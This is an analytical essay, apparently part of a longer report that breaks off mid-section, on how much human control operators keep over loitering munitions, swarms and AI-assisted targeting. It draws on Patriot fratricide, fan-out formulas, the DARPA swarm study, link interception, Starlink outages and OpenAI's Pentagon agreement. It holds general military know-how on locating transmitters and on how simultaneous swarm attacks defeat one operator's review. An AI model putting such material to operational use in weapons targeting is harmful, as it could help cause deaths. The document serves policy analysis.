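The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each target. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, and nearly everything else in the sky was friendly.

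Hawley traces the problem to well before 2003. Over some 25 years, engineers had steadily automated more of the Patriot, and its crews had changed from operators into supervisors. The Army's training and staffing did not change to match. Inexperienced soldiers often held key positions, and training consisted largely of drills. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify objects, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley quotes a description of the organisation's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them.

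#### How much time the crew had

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is more than twice as long as the dive in the example, but the crew lacked the information to decide well.

The battery had no direct voice or data link to its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed, so the battery's crew could infer little from the lack of a reply. The British inquiry also thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

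Weak communication affected other units too. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" and that even its closest connection, to battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that listed jammed communications among the causes of friendly fire incidents.

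With working links, a crew could have asked headquarters whether anyone else had identified the object. It could also have compared the object's course with the routes commanders had assigned to returning aircraft. The Army briefing recommended "procedural methods" of this kind because electronic identification had proved unreliable, and the Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft.

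The crew were sitting beside the weapon, so the missing communication was between people, as in the Kabul strike. Their judgement depended on evidence that other units held. More time would have helped only if someone could have delivered that evidence or if the object's behaviour had revealed what it was.

After the war, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new displays, software and training. Hawley wanted soldiers to make the final decision to fire, and added that uncritically agreeing with the machine was not effective supervision.

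### Missile defence and loitering munitions

Holding fire could also have killed the Patriot crew if the object had been an anti-radiation missile heading for their radar. A ballistic missile descending at 1,500 metres per second covers its last 60 km in 40 seconds, and the defenders have to launch well before it arrives, so the attack limits how long they can safely take to decide.

Users of a loitering munition have much more choice because they decide when the dive begins. Waiting usually uses fuel and may mean losing the target, but a munition with 40 minutes of fuel uses only 2.5 per cent of it in an extra minute of circling.

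Designers can therefore schedule most of the review before the dive. The munition could alert the operator when it detects a match, circle for 60 seconds and dive only if the operator has not objected. Including the 25-second dive, the operator has 85 seconds, enough for five reviews of 17 seconds each. If five munitions sent alerts at once, the operator could still stop any of them, provided the reason to stop was visible from the beginning.

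This arrangement works less well against a target that may soon disappear, such as a radar that transmits only briefly. It also gives the defenders more time to shoot the munition down. If a bus arrives during the dive, the operator still has only the remaining seconds to intervene, so early review helps more with mistakes about the target than with late changes around it.

Designers therefore partly decide how fast a weapon needs to act. Missile defence is a good reason to let some weapons fire faster than a person can judge, but it doesn't justify the same speed for a munition that can circle for half an hour.

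### Fan-out

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) defines fan-out, a measure used in research on how people control robots, as the number of robots a person can reasonably supervise at a required level of performance.

The standard formula comes from work by the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich in the early 2000s:

FO = NT / IT + 1

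Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person must spend on it before it can work alone again. While one machine works alone, the person can attend to NT / IT others, so one person can supervise NT / IT + 1 machines in total.

Suppose each munition circles for 153 seconds and then starts a dive that takes the operator 17 seconds to review. For simplicity, assume an exercise with decoys in which the operator breaks off every dive and the munition goes back to circling. The fan-out is then 153 / 17 + 1 = 10.

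Ten munitions would need the operator's attention for all 170 seconds of each cycle, and their dives would have to begin exactly 17 seconds apart.

Mary Cummings and her colleagues, who studied people supervising several drones, developed a more cautious version that includes waiting time, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine waits when the person is busy with another, has not noticed that it needs help, or has to work out what it has been doing. If the average wait is 17 seconds, the number of munitions one person can supervise falls to 153 / 34 + 1 = 5.5, which rounds down to five.

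#### Why simultaneous alerts break the estimate

Even five munitions are too many if the operator must be able to stop every dive. They take up only half the operator's time, 85 seconds in each 170-second cycle, but their dives can start too close together. If each munition starts its dive at a random moment in the cycle, two dives will begin less than nine seconds apart in about 70 per cent of cycles, and the operator can't finish both reviews before those dives end.

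Averages conceal this problem because a free minute at noon does not help an operator handle two simultaneous dives at 12:05. Adding waiting time to the formula lowers the estimate but still treats waiting as a loss of efficiency. A delivery robot stopped at a kerb can wait for its operator, as can a weapon that needs approval before it attacks, but once a supervised munition has started to dive, any wait reduces the time its operator has left to intervene.

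To guarantee that one person can review every attack, we need a different calculation. Dividing the window by the review time and rounding down gives the number of munitions that can need review at the same moment. With a 17-second review, that number is one for a 25-second window and five for the 85-second window. A person could supervise more munitions only if something prevented too many alerts from arriving together.

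Hunt and colleagues point out that fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, varies so widely with the task, the interface and the machines' behaviour that a universal number is impractical. A limit of ten weapons per operator, for example, could be too strict for slow surveillance and far too lax for a coordinated attack.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied exercises in the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Several teams developed groups of drones and wheeled robots for missions in mock towns on US Army training grounds.

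#### How the study worked

Adams and colleagues collected their data at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A "swarm commander" in a closed room, unable to see the vehicles directly, wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Small commercial drones and ground robots appeared in the model, along with simulated vehicles that the commander controlled in the same way.

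Two people took turns as commander. Both had worked on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these measurements to estimate the commander's workload, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

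#### What the workload figures show

Over 12 shifts, the algorithm produced 12,181 usable estimates and classified 377 of them, about 3 per cent, as overload. The commanders therefore seemed to have a manageable workload most of the time.

The overload came in bursts. On a day when visitors were watching and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 70 of the 432 estimates (about 16 per cent) in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The longest unbroken spell of overload in any shift lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, about ten times as long as a munition's 25-second dive. It occurred while the network linking the vehicles was failing and the commander was trying to issue orders to simulated vehicles.

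The study also lacks a measurement of visual workload, the kind that matters most for supervision, because the headset had no eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone. A fixed average can't show when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload.

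The figure of 100 counts vehicles used over a period, including simulated ones, so it does not mean that one person had 100 physical robots moving at once. On the visitors' day, a single commander launched 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The commander later deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated, since only 91 physical vehicles were available. The largest physical deployment came two days later, when two commanders shared the work.

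#### What the commanders supervised

The commanders assigned tasks to groups of drones. A typical task was to survey a building. Software then selected suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes and avoided obstacles. The team prepared larger plans before each mission, and the commander started each phase in turn. engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback in American football who selects a "play" and makes minor adjustments. She said the commanders did not steer each vehicle because "a single human can't do that".

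Controlling individual vehicles quickly became difficult. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to assign vehicles and had to select them himself. The commanders found this work tedious and prone to error, and it left them unable to think about the larger mission. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that larger swarms can increase workload, but that workload can stay constant if people control the swarm as a group instead of directing each member.

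The commanders also did not have to decide who was an enemy, because printed square codes stood for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and other objects. When a robot's camera read a code, software looked it up in a table, showed the matching icon and triggered any response the robot had to make. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with real recognition errors might create more work for the commander.

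Operators could not have judged much by sight over this link anyway. The vehicles needed a line of sight to the network's base station and lost contact from time to time. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor, capacity was limited and vehicles kept dropping off the network. Live video was impossible inside buildings. One commander recalled "flying blind" during a period when the team kept giving orders even though position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

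The study shows that trained people can direct a large group of robots through a mission, but it did not measure whether they can catch a mistaken attack by one robot.

#### Who counts as the one human

Other team members helped the commanders by watching for safety hazards and changing batteries, and one told the commander which plans and tasks to carry out. Another OFFSET team describes a different division of work in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

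That team had five roles. A commander followed the situation but did not command the swarm directly, an operator turned the plan into orders, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual vehicles. The other two roles covered work in the field.

A ratio of one person to 100 machines can therefore describe very different arrangements, depending on whether the count includes only the person who gives the orders or everyone who keeps the swarm working. The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* quotes Adams's remarks about delivery drones, in which she called the work a first step towards more data and said it was not "a final solution".

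### When the size of a swarm changes

The number of weapons a person supervises can change quickly in battle, as the enemy shoots some down and others join. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect people, using simulated drones and 34 participants recruited online.

Participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The first study, with 16 people, changed the size of the swarm by two drones at a time. The second, with 18 people, changed it by between 4 and 16 drones.

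Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. People who had just watched a slightly larger swarm tended to report a higher workload than people whose swarm had stayed the same size. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue". It disappeared after larger changes, perhaps because a sudden jump made people start afresh.

Larger changes affected accuracy. Participants identified the missing drone less often when the swarm grew by eight drones than when its size stayed the same, and more often when it shrank by eight. An operator who suddenly receives eight more munitions may therefore perform worse than one who has been watching the same total, and a limit based on steady numbers would not account for this difference.

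The experiment was very different from combat. The participants were members of the public, they controlled nothing, and software could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues expect automation to do most monitoring and people to assign tasks and deal with new problems. Stopping a mistaken attack is one of those new problems, and the study did not test it.

### Controlling the group as a whole

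Supporters of swarms can reply that a person needs to control only the group, not every member. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Meaningful Human Command*. They think meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", based on mission command, a military practice in which leaders state their purpose and the risks they accept and trust subordinates to decide how to act.

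The comparison has some force, because a colonel does not approve every shot a battalion fires, and few people would say the colonel has no control over it. But a soldier who sees a bus full of people can understand why the colonel would not want to hit it, even if the orders never mentioned buses. The soldier can also refuse to fire and can stand trial for firing. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. The analogy supports group control only as far as a munition can do what the colonel relies on the soldier to do.

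How well group control works also depends on the type of mistake. Some mistakes affect every munition in the group. For example, the crew may have launched them into the wrong area, a ceasefire may have begun, or the software may be misidentifying a town's phone masts as radars. A supervisor can notice such a mistake from two or three cases and stop the whole group with one command. One person who sees the whole group may even do better than ten operators who each see a single odd case.

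Other mistakes affect only one munition. Suppose ten munitions dive at ten radars at once, and one radar has a bus beside it. The operator has time to review only one dive, so picking at random gives a one in ten chance of reviewing the right one. A command to the whole group doesn't help the operator find the bus. If the operator sees the bus, the command can save it, but it also stops the nine legitimate attacks.

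Software could direct the operator to the most doubtful dive, which would help if it recognised what made the scene unusual. But munitions that match only radio emissions would rate all ten dives alike. With such software, the operator's control would depend on a second machine judgement about which attacks need human judgement. Madison and colleagues see a similar danger in military command systems, where people could supervise a machine's output without enough understanding or ability to intervene.

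Group control lets an operator decide where a swarm goes, what task it performs and when it stops. It does not provide the control "over individual attacks" that Article 36 originally demanded, unless the whole group's action counts as one attack.

Designers could make individual review possible by letting only one munition dive at a time. Ten attacks would then take 250 seconds, and each would get a full review. Militaries have a strong reason to resist this, because a gun protecting the radars that can destroy one munition every ten seconds would have time to shoot down all ten if they arrived 25 seconds apart, but would be overwhelmed if they arrived together. Attacking together is a large part of a swarm's military value, but it also prevents a single operator from reviewing each attack. An army could keep both the simultaneous attack and the reviews by assigning ten operators, but it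 would lose the saving in personnel.

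## What an open link gives to enemies, senior commanders and suppliers

Assigning an operator to every munition would give each attack a reviewer, but a permanent link can also give control to someone else. Enemies can listen to the link or try to send their own commands. Senior officers can watch the video from another continent and take over the decision. The companies that carry or process the data can interrupt the service.

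### How a transmission reveals its source

An enemy can locate a transmitter from its radio signal. A receiver with a directional antenna measures the direction the signal comes from, and the lines from two receivers in different places cross at the transmitter. If both receivers are 10 km away, each measures the direction to within 2 degrees, and the lines cross at right angles, the enemy has to search an area about 700 metres across, which a scout drone can do quickly.

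Enemies can detect the munition from the video it sends, and the crew's antenna from the commands it transmits. In the earlier example, the munition sent video for twenty minutes, so the radar's defenders had that long to detect it. The crew could have stayed silent until they ordered the munition to break off. But if a weapon is designed to stop when it loses contact, its crew has to send it a regular heartbeat signal throughout the flight.

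Crews can reduce this risk by transmitting in short bursts. At 2 million bits per second, a 200-bit heartbeat lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, so a crew that sends one every second transmits for 0.01 per cent of the time. Such a short burst is hard to locate, but it carries little energy, so it is easier to jam than a message sent slowly. Crews can also place the antenna some distance from their shelter. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem because it gives off no radio signal.

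A Harpy needs no link and can stay radio silent until it strikes. Because silence helps a weapon avoid detection, militaries would have a reason to want weapons that work without contact even if links were impossible to jam.

### Intercepted video and captured drones

Both enemies and allies have intercepted drone video. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that US forces in Iraq had found video from American Predator drones on militants' laptops. The drones had transmitted it unencrypted. Officials said they had no evidence that the militants had taken control of any aircraft, but the video could have shown them which places the Americans were watching.

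In 1997 Hezbollah fighters ambushed Israeli naval commandos near the Lebanese village of Ansariya, and twelve Israeli soldiers died. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said in 2010 that the group had prepared the ambush after intercepting video from Israeli drones. His claim deserves some caution, because he made it thirteen years after the ambush and had an interest in making Hezbollah look skilful.

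Publicly documented takeovers are rarer and harder to confirm. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone. Iranian officials said their specialists had seized it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Whichever account is right, Iran got the aircraft and later built drones that closely resembled it.

Removing the link does not protect a weapon against every kind of deception. Ukrainian forces have reportedly sent Russian long-range attack drones off course with false satellite-navigation signals. Those signals do not pass through a command link, so they can also divert a drone that accepts no commands.

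### Encryption and stop-only channels

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication lets a weapon's software reject commands that did not come from the operator, or that an enemy recorded earlier and resent. With a 64-bit authentication code, a random guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of success. An enemy would have a better chance with a stolen key, a software fault or a disloyal insider.

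Both protections are worth having, but they make contact harder to maintain. Every crew needs the right keys at the right time, and a crew with the wrong key cannot stop its own munition. Each weapon should have a different key, or one captured munition could endanger the rest. Encryption also makes it harder to share video with troops and allies who have different equipment. Encryption hides the content of a transmission, but an enemy may still detect and locate the transmitter.

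Designers can also limit what an intruder could achieve by limiting the commands that a weapon accepts after launch.

| Commands accepted | What the operator can do | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing through this channel |
| Stop only | End the attack | End the attack |
| Stop and resume | Pause the attack, look again and allow it | Pause the attack, or allow one that the operator had stopped |
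| New targets or areas | Redirect the weapon | Redirect the weapon |

If the link can carry only a stop command, an intruder cannot use it to turn the munition against its owner. The worst result is usually a failed attack, which an enemy could also cause by jamming a weapon that stops when it loses contact. A false stop command can still hurt people if the munition comes down on them, and it protects the intended target.

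Limiting the link to stop commands also limits the operator. If a stop is permanent, an operator who is only fairly suspicious may hesitate to send one, because it could waste an expensive munition. A stop-only link also cannot carry the new confirmation that the slow-recovery rule requires after an interruption. Designers therefore have to choose between letting a person restore permission and ensuring that nobody can restore it falsely.

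The stop-only rule also has to cover every route into the weapon. If the weapon's radio accepts software updates in flight, an intruder could replace the rule. The video transmitter should have no path to the targeting software, because video only has to travel from the weapon to the operator.

### When distant headquarters join in

In 2009 the American political scientist P. W. Singer used the phrase "tactical generals" for senior officers who use live video to direct the details of a battle. One of his examples was a four-star general who watched drone footage of a compound for two hours, personally ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb.

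Headquarters is worth involving because it has lawyers, lists of protected sites and intelligence from other sensors, and its staff are not under fire. The crew in the earlier example might see a bus and not know why it is there, while headquarters might know that an aid organisation is using it to evacuate patients. A senior officer also has the authority to accept the political consequences of an attack, or to decide that the target does not justify them.

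#### Three headquarters and one convoy

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan, a CIA Predator followed a convoy that officials believed was carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The journalist Chris Woods reconstructed the episode for The Atlantic in 2015. Officials watched its video at the CIA in Virginia, Central Command in Florida and an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia.

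General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, consulted his lawyer and held back from bombing the building the men had entered. The Predator then fired at a vehicle outside, surprising air commanders in Saudi Arabia who had been preparing their own attack. If Omar was there, he escaped.

Accounts of the night differ on important details, including who gave which order. Supporters of central direction can cite the legal advice, which may have saved civilians. Critics can note that the shared video of the convoy did not establish who was in charge, and that commanders watched it without knowing what another headquarters was about to do.

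#### Time and local knowledge

Consulting headquarters also takes time. A munition can usually circle while lawyers review an attack on a fixed radar, but once it starts its dive, headquarters can intervene only if someone there is already watching and can send the stop command directly.

The battle of Takur Ghar, a mountain in Afghanistan where seven Americans died in March 2002, shows how distance can weaken command even when video is available. Sean Naylor's history of the operation, *Not a Good Day to Die*, describes how more distant headquarters took control from an officer near the valley who knew the situation well. The headquarters staff could watch drone video, but because communications failed, a helicopter carrying a rescue force never received instructions to avoid the peak and came under fire there.

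Colonel Andrew Milani examined the battle in *Pitfalls of Technology*, a 2003 paper for the US Army War College. Before the first team tried to land, an aircraft's sensors had shown no enemy on the peak, although fighters were there. Distant commanders can easily overestimate how much they know when they cannot see what their picture leaves out.

Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the autonomy directive in 2023, discusses a related danger in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. According to the interview's introduction, the real risk is less killer drones than "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

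A launch crew 40 km from the target may know no more about it than a general 4,000 km away if both depend on the same video, and the best local knowledge may belong to a scout or an allied unit nearby. The case for local control is therefore strongest when the local person has information that the video doesn't contain.

#### Who is responsible when everyone is watching

Adding watchers may make each of them less attentive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one operator has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a bus. Three independent watchers with the same chance would together notice it 87.5 per cent of the time. If each of them relaxes because others are watching and the individual chance falls to 15 per cent, the three together would notice it only about 39 per cent of the time, which is worse than one attentive operator. If the weapon attacks unless somebody objects, the attack goes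 ahead when each watcher leaves the objection to another.

Official language may hide this problem. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for the quality of human involvement. Its meaning also depends on where the speaker draws the loop, so a general who glances at a screen, a lawyer who approved the target list and an operator with a stop button could all count as being in it.

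He wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for choosing and attacking targets. He also quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, on the expectation that "the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment". If a headquarters takes over the decision, that person can remain formally responsible for an assessment somebody else made.

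A military could keep the benefits of legal review by allowing headquarters to stop an attack but not to order one over the crew's objection. It would also need to name one person who decides when the others disagree. Mission command is meant to keep senior officers out of such details, but live video tempts them to interfere.

### Satellite services in Ukraine

A crew that uses a satellite network also depends on the company that operates it. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation of an outage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022. Three people familiar with the events told Reuters that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

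Ukrainian drones watching Russian forces stopped transmitting, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian official and an adviser to the armed forces said this was why troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook the town.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had earlier written that the company "would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish exactly how long the outage lasted or what prompted the order. Its three sources believed Musk feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke a Russian nuclear response.

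People at the front did not know whether they were facing a technical fault, sabotage or something else. That uncertainty matters for a loss-of-contact rule because a crew may wait for a fault to clear when the supplier does not intend to restore service.

The better-known story about Crimea is weaker evidence. Snopes (2023) quotes a CNN report, based on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, that Musk cut Starlink coverage as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet in 2022. Musk replied that there was no coverage to cut and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. If Musk's account is right, SpaceX still decided where the drones could connect, but made that decision before the attack.

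Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute explains in the institute's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that sea-drone operators use Starlink antennas to guide their craft and to view video for classifying targets, so they lose both in an outage.

SpaceX has also restricted what customers do with the service. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to prevent it, which she did not describe. A private company set these limits, though some opponents of drone attacks may welcome them. A military that relied on Starlink to keep a promise of continuous supervision could do so only in the uses the company allowed.

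### Outages in US Navy tests

A supplier can also cut contact by accident. In August 2025 a global Starlink outage stranded two dozen unmanned US Navy boats off California and halted a test for almost an hour, according to *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report in Marine Link. Nobody was attacking the boats, so drifting did little harm. In a war, drifting boats would be easy targets, so their navy would have a strong reason to let them keep operating without contact.

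All the boats lost the service together, but an average reliability figure would make this outage look trivial. A network that failed for one hour in a year would still be available for about 99.99 per cent of the time. A fault in a shared network can remove supervision from every weapon that uses it, wherever those weapons are, whereas a jammer usually affects one area.

The Navy had found other problems in April 2025, during tests with boats and flying drones. A safety report on the tests attributed the problems to the large amount of data needed to control several vehicles at once and found that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also identified problems with radios and a network system from two other companies.

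Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That is reasonable for a military whose alternative to Starlink is no link at all, but less reassuring for lawyers who depend on the link to keep an attack under control. A second supplier would help if its satellites, ground stations and software were independent of the first supplier's.

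### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for classified networks at the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company promises that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It bases this promise partly on running the models only in the cloud, meaning in data centres that users reach through a remote connection, and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment".

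The argument works for a weapon that has to make its own decisions after losing contact. A jammed munition cannot use a model in a distant data centre.

A weapon's autonomy depends on whether a person intervenes, not on where its computer is. Suppose a munition sends a 20-kilobyte picture to a model in the cloud over a link that carries 2 million bits per second. The transmission takes 0.08 seconds. If the model takes five seconds to choose a target and reply, a munition circling for a minute has time to wait. If no person reviews the choice, the munition and the model together select and attack targets without human intervention, even though the munition never loses contact.

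A practical objection is that nobody would want to build such a weapon. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), by a member of OpenAI's staff, calls a general-purpose model an extremely poor fit for directing a weapon and doubts that powering a killer drone from the cloud was ever a real possibility. That is plausible for small attack drones under jamming, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't support OpenAI's stronger claim that the cloud arrangement would not permit such a weapon.

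Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* collects criticism of the distinction between cloud and edge. It cites The Atlantic's report that Anthropic, a rival AI company, considered the distinction a matter of degree, because networks can connect battlefield drones to data centres. Anthropic was not a neutral critic, since it had just lost its Pentagon business in a dispute over similar limits, but its technical point does not depend on its motives.

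Transformer also cites The Verge, whose source described how models in the cloud could do most of the work leading up to a strike. For example, a model could compile a list of radar sites overnight, and a crew could load it the next morning into munitions that would need no further contact with the model. Whether a person had chosen the targets would depend on how carefully somebody checked the list.

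#### What the contract wording allows

OpenAI's public promise is broader than the contract language it has published. The relevant sentence of the contract bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That condition matters because US rules are fairly permissive. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that, as far as its contributors knew, only department policy specifically governs autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement but does not ban these weapons.

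OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so that later changes would not loosen its limits. The published excerpt only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The missing date could become important because the Pentagon has since received orders to rewrite the directive. Other parts of the contract may settle which version applies, but OpenAI has not published them.

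The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points to a similar difference between the two companies' principles. Anthropic asked for human "oversight" of autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of human "responsibility" for the use of force. An organisation can assign responsibility after an attack even if nobody could intervene during it.

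#### How OpenAI would check

OpenAI says it can verify compliance because it runs the models itself. It uses classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers as permitted or forbidden, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the department. A classifier might recognise a request to pick a target, but The Verge's source objected that a classifier could not confirm whether a person had reviewed the model's choice before the strike, since that review would happen outside the model.

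OpenAI also describes its staff as "in the loop", the phrase that DiNapoli criticises, but it does not say that they approve individual attacks. According to Transformer, Altman reportedly told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of the technology.

Later disclosures raised doubts about how far the military wanted a supplier's software to refuse requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) describes a contract document that asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". The document was released after The Intercept sued. OpenAI says that it was an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the final agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The dispute is unresolved,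 and a request for fewer refusals would not by itself show that anyone planned to use the model in a weapon.

### Whether dependence on a server is human control

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that cloud networks can run automated decision-making systems but also make them easier to command, control or cut off. Being able to cut them off is a safeguard, because if a model starts choosing the wrong targets, its supplier can disable it everywhere without having to recover thousands of drones.

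Suppose the munition in the earlier example sends every picture to a server, where a model returns "attack" or "do not attack". The munition is in constant contact with the server and does nothing without a reply, so anyone who breaks the link stops it. But no person has looked at the bus, so people have no more control over that attack than over one by a Harpy.

A technician who can switch off the server can stop the weapon, but the technician sees the state of the server, not the road beside the radar, and the switch stops every munition that depends on the server. Musk's reported order over Kherson was a decision of this kind. It had large effects on the battle, but it was not a judgement about any particular target, and Musk was outside the Ukrainian chain of command.

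Military officials have a reasonable objection to giving suppliers more of this power. The Decoder reports that during the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that a private contractor could not dictate how the government used its tools for national security. Governments answer to voters and courts for their wars, at least in principle, while a company's managers answer mainly to its owners. But the University of Oxford's commentary on the OpenAI deal notes that the parties negotiated its safeguards in private and without congressional oversight, so the government's public accountability was weak too.

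A remote server could support human control if it were designed to withhold permission to attack until a named officer had viewed a current picture and confirmed the target. OpenAI's published account does not describe such a check. The server could also keep a record for investigators, which would prove that the officer had confirmed the target but not that they had thought about it. The military would still have to decide what the munition does when the server fails.

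## Control set before launch instead of during the attack

Crews have good reason to make their decisions before launch if enemies, headquarters or suppliers might interfere with the link. Soldiers have long done this with other weapons. An artillery shell may be in the air for a minute and nobody can recall it, but few people would say the gunners had no control over it. They chose the target and knew roughly where the shell would land and what it would do there.

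Devitt (2021) makes a similar point about archery in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. An expert archer who prepares the shot, senses the wind and shoots during a lull has meaningful control of the arrow. A novice who shoots rashly does not, though neither can affect the arrow once it has left the bow. Devitt adds that control also depends on how long a projectile takes to arrive and on what might happen in the meantime. An arrow takes a second or two, while a loitering munition may take hours.

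### Limits on target, area, time and number

People can make an autonomous weapon's effects easier to foresee by limiting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. In the earlier example, the crew might allow the munition to attack one model of air-defence radar, within a 5 km by 5 km square, for 20 minutes after launch.

Limiting the type of target works best when few civilian objects resemble that type, and the larger the area, the more of these objects the munition can come across. Suppose there is, on average, one civilian transmitter per 500 square kilometres that the software would mistake for the radar. A province of 10,000 square kilometres would contain about 20 of them, while the crew's square would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing one.

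A time limit keeps the crew's information fairly recent, and it can also back up the limit on area. The munition relies on its navigation system to stay inside the square, so an enemy who sends false satellite signals may lead it out. But a munition that flies at 150 km/h with fuel for 20 minutes cannot get more than 50 km from the crew, even if its navigation system miscalculates its position.

A limit on the number of attacks limits the harm from a repeated mistake. A loitering munition can strike only once because it destroys itself. An armed drone with eight missiles could hit eight phone masts before anyone noticed that its software was misclassifying them as radars. If it needed new permission after two attacks, it would hit at most two masts, though the limit would not make either attack more accurate.

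These limits don't need a communication link, but the people who set them have to know how the weapon behaves within them. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* uses the term "context control" for limiting the circumstances of use. It argues that both context control and an understanding of the weapon and its surroundings make the weapon more predictable.

The best argument for setting limits before launch is that the people who set them can often judge better than the person supervising the attack. A commander planning a strike may have a day, a lawyer, a map of nearby schools and the weapon's test results. The operator in the example has 25 seconds and perhaps nine other munitions to watch. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a commander's constraints can matter more than last-minute interventions, and that operators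 may in some ways have the least control of anyone involved.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain how people can control a system without steering or watching it. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help but be unable to go outside, because the phobia stops them from acting on a good reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose to rely on the coin.

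Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and turn the theory's two requirements into conditions for controlling the weapon.

#### Tracking

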